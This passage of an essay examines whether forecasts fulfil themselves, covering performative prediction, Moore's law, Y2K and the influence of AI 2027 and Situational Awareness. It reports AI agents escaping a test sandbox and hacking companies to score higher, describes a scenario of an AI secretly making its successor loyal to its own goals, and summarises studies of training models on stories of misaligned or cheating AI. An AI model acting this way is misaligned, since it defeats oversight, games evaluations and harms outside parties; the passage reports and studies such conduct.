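| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast gives the true chance of heads, while the optimal one overstates it by nearly seven percentage points. The optimal forecast still has a smaller average error, because it pushes the coin towards heads and so makes the result easier to predict. A forecaster paid more for a lower average error would therefore earn more by exaggerating.

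"Optimal" here means only that the error is as small as possible. A lender could in principle reduce its error by charging such high interest that nearly every borrower defaulted. Stable models are close to optimal when the response to predictions is weak, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can in general be far from it.

The bank's natural reaction to changing data is to refit the model, see how borrowers respond and refit it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges on a single stable model if

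ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the error must rise as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the model or the data changes. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × β ÷ γ. Refitting can fail to settle unless this factor is below 1.

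For the straight-line formula with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b. The condition therefore holds only when b is between −1 and 1, which is why the forecasts settled when b was 0.5 or −0.5 but bounced back and forth when it was −1.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that refitting to data from several past rounds converges in a wider range of cases than refitting to only the latest. In the example with b = −1, forecasts of 20 and 0 led to outcomes of 0 and 20. A forecaster who fits both outcomes publishes their average, 10, which is correct.

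These results assume that a given model always has the same effect. Borrowers may learn to work around a model, and readers may stop believing a forecaster who has been wrong, so D(θ) can change between rounds. Refitting also requires the event to happen repeatedly. A bank sees thousands of loans a year, but someone forecasting when a technology will first arrive sees the outcome once.

### How the chip industry made Moore's law a schedule

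Moore's law began as a forecast and later became a plan for the chip industry. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) quotes Gordon Moore's recollection of revising the forecast in 1975: "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". The forecast drew wider attention after 1977, when Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, published Moore's graphs in two popular articles.

By the 1980s, companies were planning around Moore's law. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, describes how makers of memory chips came to release a new generation every three years. Each felt it had to keep to this timetable because it believed its competitors would, and probably not because the pace was the most profitable in itself.

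In the 1990s the industry made the timetable explicit. American chip companies had formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, and the Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. In 1992 the companies began to publish a roadmap. The National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) reports that hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on it, and that it covered the next 15 years. The roadmap set out which technologies the next generations of chips would need and when, and identified problems that could delay the rest. This was useful because a chip factory combines many technologies from different suppliers. A company that makes machines for printing circuits gains little from having one ready two years before anyone can supply the materials it needs.

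The pace then increased. The 1994 roadmap still had a new generation every three years, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap scheduled the following one for only two years after that. Each generation halved the area of a component. If that also halves the component's cost, shortening the gap between generations from three years to two makes the cost fall by 29 percent a year instead of 21 percent.

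It is unclear how much of this acceleration the roadmap caused, because companies moved faster than it called for. They beat the 1994 schedule, and when the 1999 roadmap called for a return to a slower cycle, they ignored it and introduced the next generation in 2001, after two years. The roadmap may still have influenced them by setting a minimum pace that every company tried to beat. But Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also pressing American companies to move faster, and Mollick considers foreign competition critical to maintaining the pace in the early 1980s as well. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to determine how much of the speed-up came from coordinating the research and how much from suppliers believing the announcement that it would happen.

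Someone judging by prices could easily overstate the effect. Memory chip prices fell by about 12 percent a year between 1991 and 1995, and by 64 percent a year over the next three years. Even on Flamm's most generous assumptions, the two-year cycle explains a fall of only 50 percent a year. He attributes much of the rest to temporary causes, such as swings in demand and stronger competition.

The prophecy may also have been less accurate than it seems. Moore first forecast a doubling every year and later every two years, while journalists settled on 18 months. Mollick argues that the law seems so accurate partly because people kept revising it to fit the industry. Moore's 1975 graph also shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible.

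An article in the trade magazine Bits&Chips goes further, describing an argument that Moore's law was in a way inevitable. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially too, and on this view Soviet engineers cut off from the West would eventually have achieved the same with chips. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies support this, since many of them improved steadily without a roadmap as elaborate as the chip industry's. But that shows only that chips would probably have improved exponentially anyway, not that they would have improved as fast, and the article says the pace may depend on the society. The roadmap's most likely effect was to get hundreds of companies ready for the same generation of chips at the same time. Its effect on how far chips had advanced by, say, 2005 is much less certain.

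### The year-2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems, which cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide by one widely quoted estimate. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

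Either the warnings led people to prevent a disaster or there was never going to be one. The forecast of damage was high and the actual damage was close to zero. In the straight-line formula, that fits a large a with a strongly negative b just as well as it fits a small a.

The fault was real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. A system that processed images from American spy satellites failed for several hours at the start of 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These cases show that unrepaired programs could do harm, but not that thousands of failures would have combined to bring down a banking system.

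The best evidence that Y2K was a false alarm comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, but had few serious problems. The same was true of many small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded from such comparisons that much of the spending was unnecessary and that waiting to fix whatever broke would often have been cheaper.

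The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the warnings helped these places too. They bought much of their software from international companies that had already repaired it for other customers. Some also relied less on computers, and particularly on the old custom-built programs most at risk.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone starts out thinking that a prevented disaster and a false alarm are equally likely. A quiet New Year in the United States doesn't change those odds, because it is expected either way. A quiet New Year in a country that barely prepared is more informative. Suppose the chance of that was 20 percent if the danger was real and 95 percent if it wasn't. The probability of a prevented disaster then falls from 50 to 17 percent. But if other people's repairs raise the 20 percent to 60, the probability of a prevented disaster falls only to 39 percent.

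The two explanations can also both be true, but of different systems. Large banks and government departments had millions of lines of old code full of dates, and repairing it was probably worthwhile. The predictions of falling aircraft and widespread blackouts were probably false alarms, since much of the equipment involved made little or no use of the year. Some organisations found out which group a system belonged to by copying the unrepaired system, setting the copy's clock forward to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened. This showed what that system would have done if nobody had heeded the warning, but no one could run the same test on a whole economy.

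## Do AI forecasts help produce the AI they predict?

Chip makers used Moore's law as a timetable, and some critics think AI companies and their investors are now doing the same with forecasts of AI. If so, forecasters deserve part of the blame for rapid AI progress and less credit for predicting it.

### What the argument has to show

The critics' argument has five steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

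| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A forecaster presents a trend as what will happen | The wording of the forecast, including how prominently it states its uncertainty |
| Readers take that future as settled | Comparisons of what people believe before and after reading it |
| They invest, or hurry to beat rivals, because of it | Records of decisions or testimony from those who made them, plus a reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently |
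| The extra money and effort keep the trend going | An estimate of how much slower progress would have been without them |
| The method looks confirmed | Scorecards that count the forecast as correct without asking what caused the outcome |

It is easy to check what a forecast said, but much harder to find out what readers came to believe, what they did about it and how much difference that made. Scorecards usually leave out what caused the outcomes, as does the one in which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario.

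Extra money also speeds up an exponential trend less than one might expect. If training compute quadruples every year and forecasts led companies to use 10 percent more of it than they otherwise would have, they would reach any given level only about 25 days sooner. Doubling the compute would get them there six months sooner. Forecasts would have a much larger effect if they raised the growth rate, since compute that quadruples each year grows 64-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if it triples. A critic who says that forecasts sustain the trend therefore needs evidence that forecasts keep spending growing, which is harder to get than evidence that they once attracted some money.

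### Huang and Dai on making one future seem inevitable

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society at Anthropic, criticised *AI 2027* in a post soon after it came out. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Hyperstition*, she noted that *AI 2027*'s authors said they didn't want their story to come true. But she thought they made it more likely by presenting frightening outcomes as unavoidable and burying their main assumptions and the points where people could intervene.

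"Hyperstition" is the idea that people can bring something about by saying it. The blog post gives the example of a man who dreamed of buying a historic mansion and turning it into a museum. He told himself every day that he would buy it, and eventually he did. It worked because he and the family whose help he needed heard about the plan so often that they became convinced.

Huang developed her criticism in a conversation with the writer Jessica Dai for Reboot, saying she would rather treat the future as something people construct than as something they predict. Her example of a self-fulfilling belief was venture capital, where hype brings a company a lot of money, which then helps it win its market. Dai compared the effect to international rivalry, where a government's response to an imagined threat can create a real one, as in Merton's example of two countries that expect war.

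Dai also gave an example of a forecast that may have helped prevent what it predicted. Some people think that confident predictions of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her supporters at home. Dai admitted that this would be hard to establish, since few people would say they stayed home for that reason.

Each side can cite the wording of *AI 2027*. Its introduction says it depicts one of many possible futures, and a note before the events of 2027 explains why the authors are much less certain from then on. But the story is a single smooth narrative with dates, and Huang complained that the authors anchored readers to one line on a graph while saying their margins of error were very wide. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo said that some readers did think the authors more confident than they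 were, though most did not. He had hoped other people's scenarios would show how many ways things could go, but a contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

There is little evidence about what readers concluded from the scenario. Huang mentioned a friend in AI safety who found it depressing and discouraging. If many safety researchers felt that way and gave up, AI might become more dangerous but would not necessarily arrive sooner. The argument that forecasts are self-fulfilling depends on readers having responded by investing in AI or racing to build it.

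### Recht on forecasts as company plans

Recht makes a similar-sounding criticism when he calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", but he implies a different cause. He argues that progress is exponential because AI companies receive exponentially growing resources. In that case, the companies' plans explain both the forecast and the outcome. A forecast based on those plans could be accurate without influencing the outcome, just as someone who has seen an architect's drawings can predict a building's shape without helping to build it.

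If this explains much of a forecast's accuracy, there is less reason to think that the forecast influenced events. Kokotajlo's own account partly supports Recht. He told Sun that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* to happen and are too busy making it happen to write about it.

Recht also criticizes the influence of forecasts. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, to describe forecasts and risk assessments that seem to bring uncertainty under control by putting numbers on it. Jasanoff argues that they make political choices look technical, so that only people with the right expertise get a say. A forecast could then speed up AI development without attracting any investment, if people who would have opposed that development decided they weren't qualified to object.

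This is plausible, but opposition has grown since *AI 2027* appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a campaign against rapid AI development that began with sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres, then won support among senior staff at the leading companies. The forecasts clearly didn't prevent this opposition, though it might have grown faster without them.

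Recht (2026) says in *Beyond the Forecast* that putting a forecast on paper is the first step to making it come true. His example is a description of his own university course, which he wrote in August and which was accurate by December. But Recht decided what to teach, so he had much more control over his course than an outside forecaster has over OpenAI. His example fits chief executives' predictions about their own company's next product much better.

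### Véliz on predictions as exercises of power

In the book *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more generally that statements about what people will do are never facts, because the future doesn't exist yet, and that they are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She thinks even a sincere prediction can change who has political influence.

In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) says she thinks most predictions, including those of technology executives, contain "veiled orders". An executive who calls a product the most important in human history wants people to buy it, and one who calls it terrifying may want the power to control it. She advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who would gain if people believed it. She argues that predictions can fulfil themselves only if people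 believe them and act accordingly, and points out that consumers have rejected camera glasses before.

Her questions help readers judge how far to trust a forecaster, but not whether the forecast is right. An executive with shares to sell may still be correct about what the product will do. Consumers who doubt a forecast about glasses can also choose not to buy them, but the public's disbelief won't stop a race between companies, because fear of rivals can draw a company into a race that it thinks is probably imaginary.

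Martin Cohen's review of Véliz's book, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), is largely critical. Cohen objects that some statements about the future are true, such as that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow. He also says Véliz attacks predictions while making statistical ones herself, such as how income is probably divided between two Americans who together earn $10 million a year. He dislikes her closing advice to live in the present and lose interest in worldly power, because people trying to stop the bombing of civilians, or to protect nature from governments, must think about possible futures and need power.

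Cohen's point about truth barely weakens Véliz's main claim, since someone can control people with a true prediction as easily as with a false one. His objection to her remedy is stronger. Anyone who wants a law to restrict AI has to say what AI would probably do without it, which is a prediction. In her essay, Véliz asks citizens to be more demanding and to help build the future they want, so she isn't simply telling people to withdraw. But to do this, citizens also need some idea of what will happen if they don't act.

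Véliz's account of motives fits a company selling a product better than it fits the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. Like any author, the nonprofit gains attention and influence from its forecasts, but Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying the superintelligence it predicts (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

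A footnote in AI 2027 says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect, and that its writers are emphatically not doing this: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This answers the suspicion that they secretly want the race they describe, but not Huang's point about the scenario's effects, since a sincere warning can still cause a panic.

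In a fuller reply to Sun, Kokotajlo said he was seriously worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in pitches to investors and cite competition with China or with a less careful company as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thought they wanted to do these things anyway and would find some other justification without the scenario. He also thought the benefits of telling the public were much greater than the risks. If a bus seemed to be heading for a cliff, he said, he would feel silly telling the passengers not to talk about it in case the driver accelerated.

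The bus comparison works only if the driver is more likely to brake than to accelerate on hearing the warning. Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read *AI 2027*, gave mixed evidence on this in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Critics could take this as a sign that he had learned to see AI as a race, though defenders could reply that he took the idea of a pause seriously enough not to reject it. American officials had worried about technological competition with China for years, so he probably didn't get that concern from *AI 2027*, but nobody knows how he would have answered if he had never read it.

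There is better evidence that a warning once helped to speed AI up. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so his account of it is much stronger evidence than an outsider's guess.

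Yudkowsky's influence doesn't show that *AI 2027* had a similar effect. He mostly argued about what advanced AI would do rather than extending trends, and he was one of very few people discussing AGI at the time. By 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. One more forecast adds less when people have already heard several, which supports Kokotajlo's claim that he made little difference to the companies. This reasoning perhaps applies less to investors and officials, who may have known much less about AI than the companies' staff.

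Because company leaders make predictions too, the public would still hear forecasts about AI if independent forecasters stopped publishing, but mostly from people with something to sell. Huang made a more moderate suggestion, that the authors should have waited to publish the scenario until their policy recommendations were ready. The proposal to delay superintelligence came out 15 months after the scenario, so waiting for it would have kept the warning from the public until July 2026.

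Predictions of danger can also attract money for precautions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) connects stories about superintelligence with how funders allocate money, and reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation was worried about the risks years before *AI 2027* was published, so its funding is evidence that such warnings as a whole have had an effect, but little evidence of the effect of any one scenario.

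### *Situational Awareness* and the Stargate project

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024, is probably the best recent example for critics who say that forecasts help produce the AI they predict. It predicted AGI by 2027 and told the American government that it must not fall behind China. Some people think the essay helped bring about Stargate, the data-centre project that President Trump announced in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years.

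According to a 2025 Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials urgently passed the essay around. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, told Fortune that many people there were annoyed with him for promoting a race to AGI that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

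The fund contributes less directly to building AI than its size suggests. It mostly bets on publicly listed companies, such as chip makers and power companies. When it buys existing shares, the money goes to whoever sold them. Demand for the shares may push up their price, which makes it easier for the companies to raise money later. But even if the whole $1.5 billion had gone straight into data centres, it would have been 0.3 percent of the amount announced for Stargate.

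Aschenbrenner may have had more influence on other investors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train, and AI shares fell sharply. One large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine". However, the story comes from an adviser to Aschenbrenner's own fund, and holding shares contributes much less directly to AI development than building a data centre does.

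The claim about Stargate could mean that the essay caused the project, or only that it helped get the project announced at the White House. The essay is very unlikely to have started the project. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data-centre project called Stargate. Aschenbrenner's essay came out more than two months later and cited the reported plan as evidence for the trend. The partners and budget later changed, but OpenAI already wanted to build on that scale.

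Its supposed role in the White House announcement is harder to rule out. Some people credit the essay with persuading Republicans to take AI seriously enough to support the project publicly. The timing fits, since the announcement came only seven months after the essay, and officials had been reading it. But there is a simpler explanation. In *Altman's Opportunism Should Worry Trump*, Brown describes how Altman worked to befriend the new administration, attended Trump's inauguration and appeared at the news conference the next day. A new president also had obvious reasons to welcome a $500 billion investment. Testimony from the officials who arranged the event could show whether the essay mattered, but the people who credit it have offered none.

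If Aschenbrenner had great influence in Washington, one would also expect the government to have followed more of his advice. He argued against building the most important data centres in Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that a branch of Stargate was under construction there by 2026, with an eventual capacity of five gigawatts, and that the Trump administration had approved the export of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Dubach counts eight of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure as correct and eight as wrong, including a voluntary merger of the AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and tighter export controls.

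That pattern suggests the essay didn't steer policy in detail. Officials may still have taken its main message, that America must win, and ignored the rest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, feared something similar. He told Fortune that people who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner didn't agree with them.

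An AI governance expert told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it very well. If so, the companies would have wanted to build just as much without him. The essay's effect would have been on people outside the companies, who might otherwise have heard the same ideas months later or less persuasively. It seems most likely that, without the essay, Stargate would have gone ahead on the same schedule with a less prominent launch, in which case the essay changed the project's publicity more than its size.

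### The 2026 calls to slow down

Defenders of forecasting can point to events in mid-2026 as a sign that warnings lead to restraint. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let AI developers around the world pause together. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. The next day Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development.

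*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces the employees' statement. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but this did not commit either company to doing anything differently on its own. When METR examined Anthropic in October, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year or so earlier.

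Recent incidents seem to explain the timing better than forecasts do. Axios attributes the growing demand for government action to the companies' own disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it said its AI was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training because of it.

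People had been warning about advanced AI for at least a decade without getting this response, and *AI 2027* had been public for almost 16 months, so the forecasts were evidently not enough on their own. They may still have helped people recognize the danger and respond faster when it appeared. Someone who had read about AI agents deceiving their developers might have taken the July break-ins more seriously than someone who had never considered the possibility.

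There are some signs that published forecasts influenced the people who signed the statement. It opens by saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is a forecast. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed it, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the 1960s, and *AI 2027* is built around it. But the signers work on AI every day, and could have become worried because of their own models or colleagues. To show that published forecasts changed their minds, someone would have to ask them what they had read, when they became worried and whether they would have signed after the July incident anyway.

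The companies could also have had other motives for their endorsements. Kokotajlo told Sun about an unpublished scenario he had written at OpenAI, in which companies that fell behind suddenly began to favor regulation because it would hold back the leader. That motive doesn't fit very well here, since the statement had support at several of the leading companies, but a shared slowdown could still suit a company that wanted to spend less on keeping up.

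The evidence that forecasts encouraged restraint is therefore about as indirect as the evidence that they contributed to Stargate. In both cases, influential people had probably read the forecasts, but there is a good alternative explanation for what they did. Defenders of forecasting apply a double standard if they credit *AI 2027* with the calls to slow down but insist that *Situational Awareness* had nothing to do with Stargate, and so do critics who argue the reverse.

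Both effects could also be real, because the two sides are often talking about different outcomes. Publishing *AI 2027* could speed up AI progress slightly by getting investors interested, and could also make the catastrophe in its "race" ending less likely by alarming the people who could prevent it.

### Forecasts as training data

Forecasts could also affect AI without changing any human decision. The text that language models learn from includes stories and predictions about AI. If many of these describe AIs deceiving their developers and seizing power, a model that plays the part of an AI assistant might learn to behave that way. *AI 2027* says that ideas from science fiction seem to appear in the behaviour of real AI.

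In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and behave well, and reward it for solving problems. How much AI forecasts in the pretraining text affect the model's behavior depends largely on whether habits from pretraining survive post-training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, with other text. The remaining two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about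 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a choice between an aligned action, meaning one consistent with what the developers wanted, and a misaligned one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the situations based on texts about AI safety. One situation comes from the part of *AI 2027* in which an AI has to design its successor. The model must choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals.

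The researchers had generated thousands of the artificial documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They held back the other 1,503 questions to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
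|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but examples of good behavior had a much larger effect than examples of bad behavior. Adding billions of tokens about misbehaving AI raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Even the worst model chose the misaligned answer only about half the time, as random guessing would. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

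The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. In the main experiment, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only towards the end of training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

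This partly supports *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expected post-training to matter much more than pretraining. The group cited a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on fake documents describing how Claude cheats on its tasks. The model then cheated more often, but even simple post-training to improve its behaviour removed nearly all of the effect. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that the group somewhat underestimated pretraining, since a quarter of the answers still differed after identical post-training. Companies now use far more post-training than Tice and colleagues did, including kinds they left out, so the difference could be smaller in those companies' models. The test also only asked models to pick an answer, and a model that picks the right one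 may act differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

None of this shows that a particular forecast has made AI more dangerous. The filter removed fiction, news and technical papers as well as forecasts, so the difference between 45 and 31 percent reflects nearly everything people have written about AI. A 50,000-token scenario would make up about one part in 100,000 of the documents about misaligned AI that the researchers added. If a thousand websites copied or discussed it at the same length, the total would still be only about 1 percent. The AI Futures Project calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" for this reason, but mentions a possible exception in which an AI might recognise itself in a scenario that turned out to be very accurate.

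Kokotajlo thinks that a company whose AI would take over because it had read *AI 2027* has much bigger problems. He compares it to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board the rocket even then. His argument is a good reason not to rely on clean training data for safety, but an easy improvement is still worth making. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of well-behaved AI in only the last 1 percent of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the models that received such examples lost between two and four percentage points on general tests of ability. Developers can therefore do a good deal about this effect themselves, without asking forecasters to stop publishing.

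## Making and publishing forecasts that do not steer the outcome

Forecasters can take several precautions against steering the events they predict, and institutions outside AI have used some of them for decades. There is little evidence that these precautions work, because it is hard to show what a less careful forecast would have changed.

### Recommendations and interests

Someone who wants a law passed has a reason to extend the most alarming trend available, and may do so without noticing. Forecasters can resist this temptation more easily if they keep recommendations out of their forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills for the United States Congress but makes no policy recommendations.

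The drawback is that readers may learn that something bad is coming without learning what they could do about it. *AI 2027* describes itself in its introduction as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its authors published their proposals 15 months later. Huang complained about this gap. A forecaster can avoid both problems by publishing the forecast and the recommendations on the same day as separate documents, so that readers can accept one and reject the other.

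Forecasters should also disclose their employers, investments and funders. When Alexander announced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he mentioned that team member Jonas Vollmer's investment firm was an early investor in Anthropic. He presented this as a sign of skill at forecasting AI, but it is also a financial interest in an AI company, and readers should be told so.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak safeguard on its own. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher estimates, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Sarma and colleagues recommend a stronger safeguard, making forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But independent forecasters usually know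 less than the organisations themselves. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's internal data only under an agreement that let the company redact the results.

### Stating which reactions the forecast assumes

Every forecast about society assumes something about how people will react to events, whether or not the forecaster mentions it. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that current laws will generally stay the same. Congress will change some of them, so the office's projections are often poor predictions, but they give legislators a fixed baseline for comparing new bills. The AI Futures Project now similarly assumes that no government slows AI down.

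If a forecast covers only the near future, fewer reactions to it can affect the outcome. Some forecasters of Covid-19 cases kept their forecasts short-range because new public health measures take time to affect case numbers. Similarly, a forecast of AI abilities three months ahead depends mostly on models that companies are already training. But such a short forecast is little use to someone planning a power station or a treaty.

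### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who expects a particular reaction to a forecast can instead make a separate forecast for each possible reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how this can work even when no single forecast would be correct. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80 percent leads to few cases and a forecast of 20 percent leads to many, so any single forecast is wrong. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

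Boeken and colleagues prove that, unless the forecaster knows more about how people respond, making a forecast conditional works only if the condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence. A forecast of AI progress "if governments limit training runs" accounts for its effect on that decision, but investors may also read the forecast and spend more. The condition also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The forecast can still influence which dish she orders there. Similarly, "limit training runs" leaves open how strict the limit is and how long it lasts.

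Another problem with conditional forecasts is that nobody can check most of them. If the government orders distancing, no one finds out how many cases there would have been without it.

Readers can also easily mistake a correlation for an effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes because a bad economy in 2026 helps the Democrats win and then continues. Similarly, governments might limit AI training because AI is advancing unusually fast. A forecaster could then correctly predict faster progress where limits exist, and a careless reader would conclude that limits speed AI up. To avoid this, the forecaster can hold the background constant, for example by comparing futures in which AI has advanced equally far by the day the limits begin. Ten yes-or-no background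 facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but Alexander notes that an AI forecaster could work through them for a modest fee.

Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasters to make separate projections for different investment and diplomatic choices, as climate scientists do for different emissions paths. They argue that an official learns little from being told an event has a 20 percent chance of happening unless the official also knows which decisions would change that probability.

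Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) begins to do this for AI risk, with a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various disasters. In September 2026 their median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 0.47 percent. When each model assumed that AI abilities six months later, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would make the median about 0.67 percent. This is less useful to a minister than a forecast conditional on a policy, because a minister can choose a policy but not a score on the index. The institute has also produced some preliminary forecasts conditional on policies.

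### Estimating the effect of publication

Forecasters can often show that their own influence is small compared with their margin of error. If compute quadruples every year, persuading companies to use 1 percent more of it, which would be a lot for one publication, means reaching any given level less than three days sooner. A forecaster whose range is a year wide can ignore that. The calculation doesn't cover a forecast that raises the growth rate of spending or changes a single large decision, such as whether a government signs a treaty. For such decisions, conditional forecasts are the better precaution.

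An experiment could replace some of the guesswork about how a scenario affects its readers. Before publishing it, forecasters could show it to a randomly chosen half of a group of investors and officials, and give the other half the same data without the story. Both halves would then estimate how likely a slowdown is and say how they would divide a budget between building AI and making it safe. This would cost much less than writing *AI 2027* did. But it would measure only what people say shortly after reading, and an official may act differently a year later.

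### *AI 2027*'s two endings

A forecaster who publishes only one detailed scenario encourages readers to treat it as settled. Publishing several, each with a probability, should make that less likely, but it means more work for forecasters and readers.

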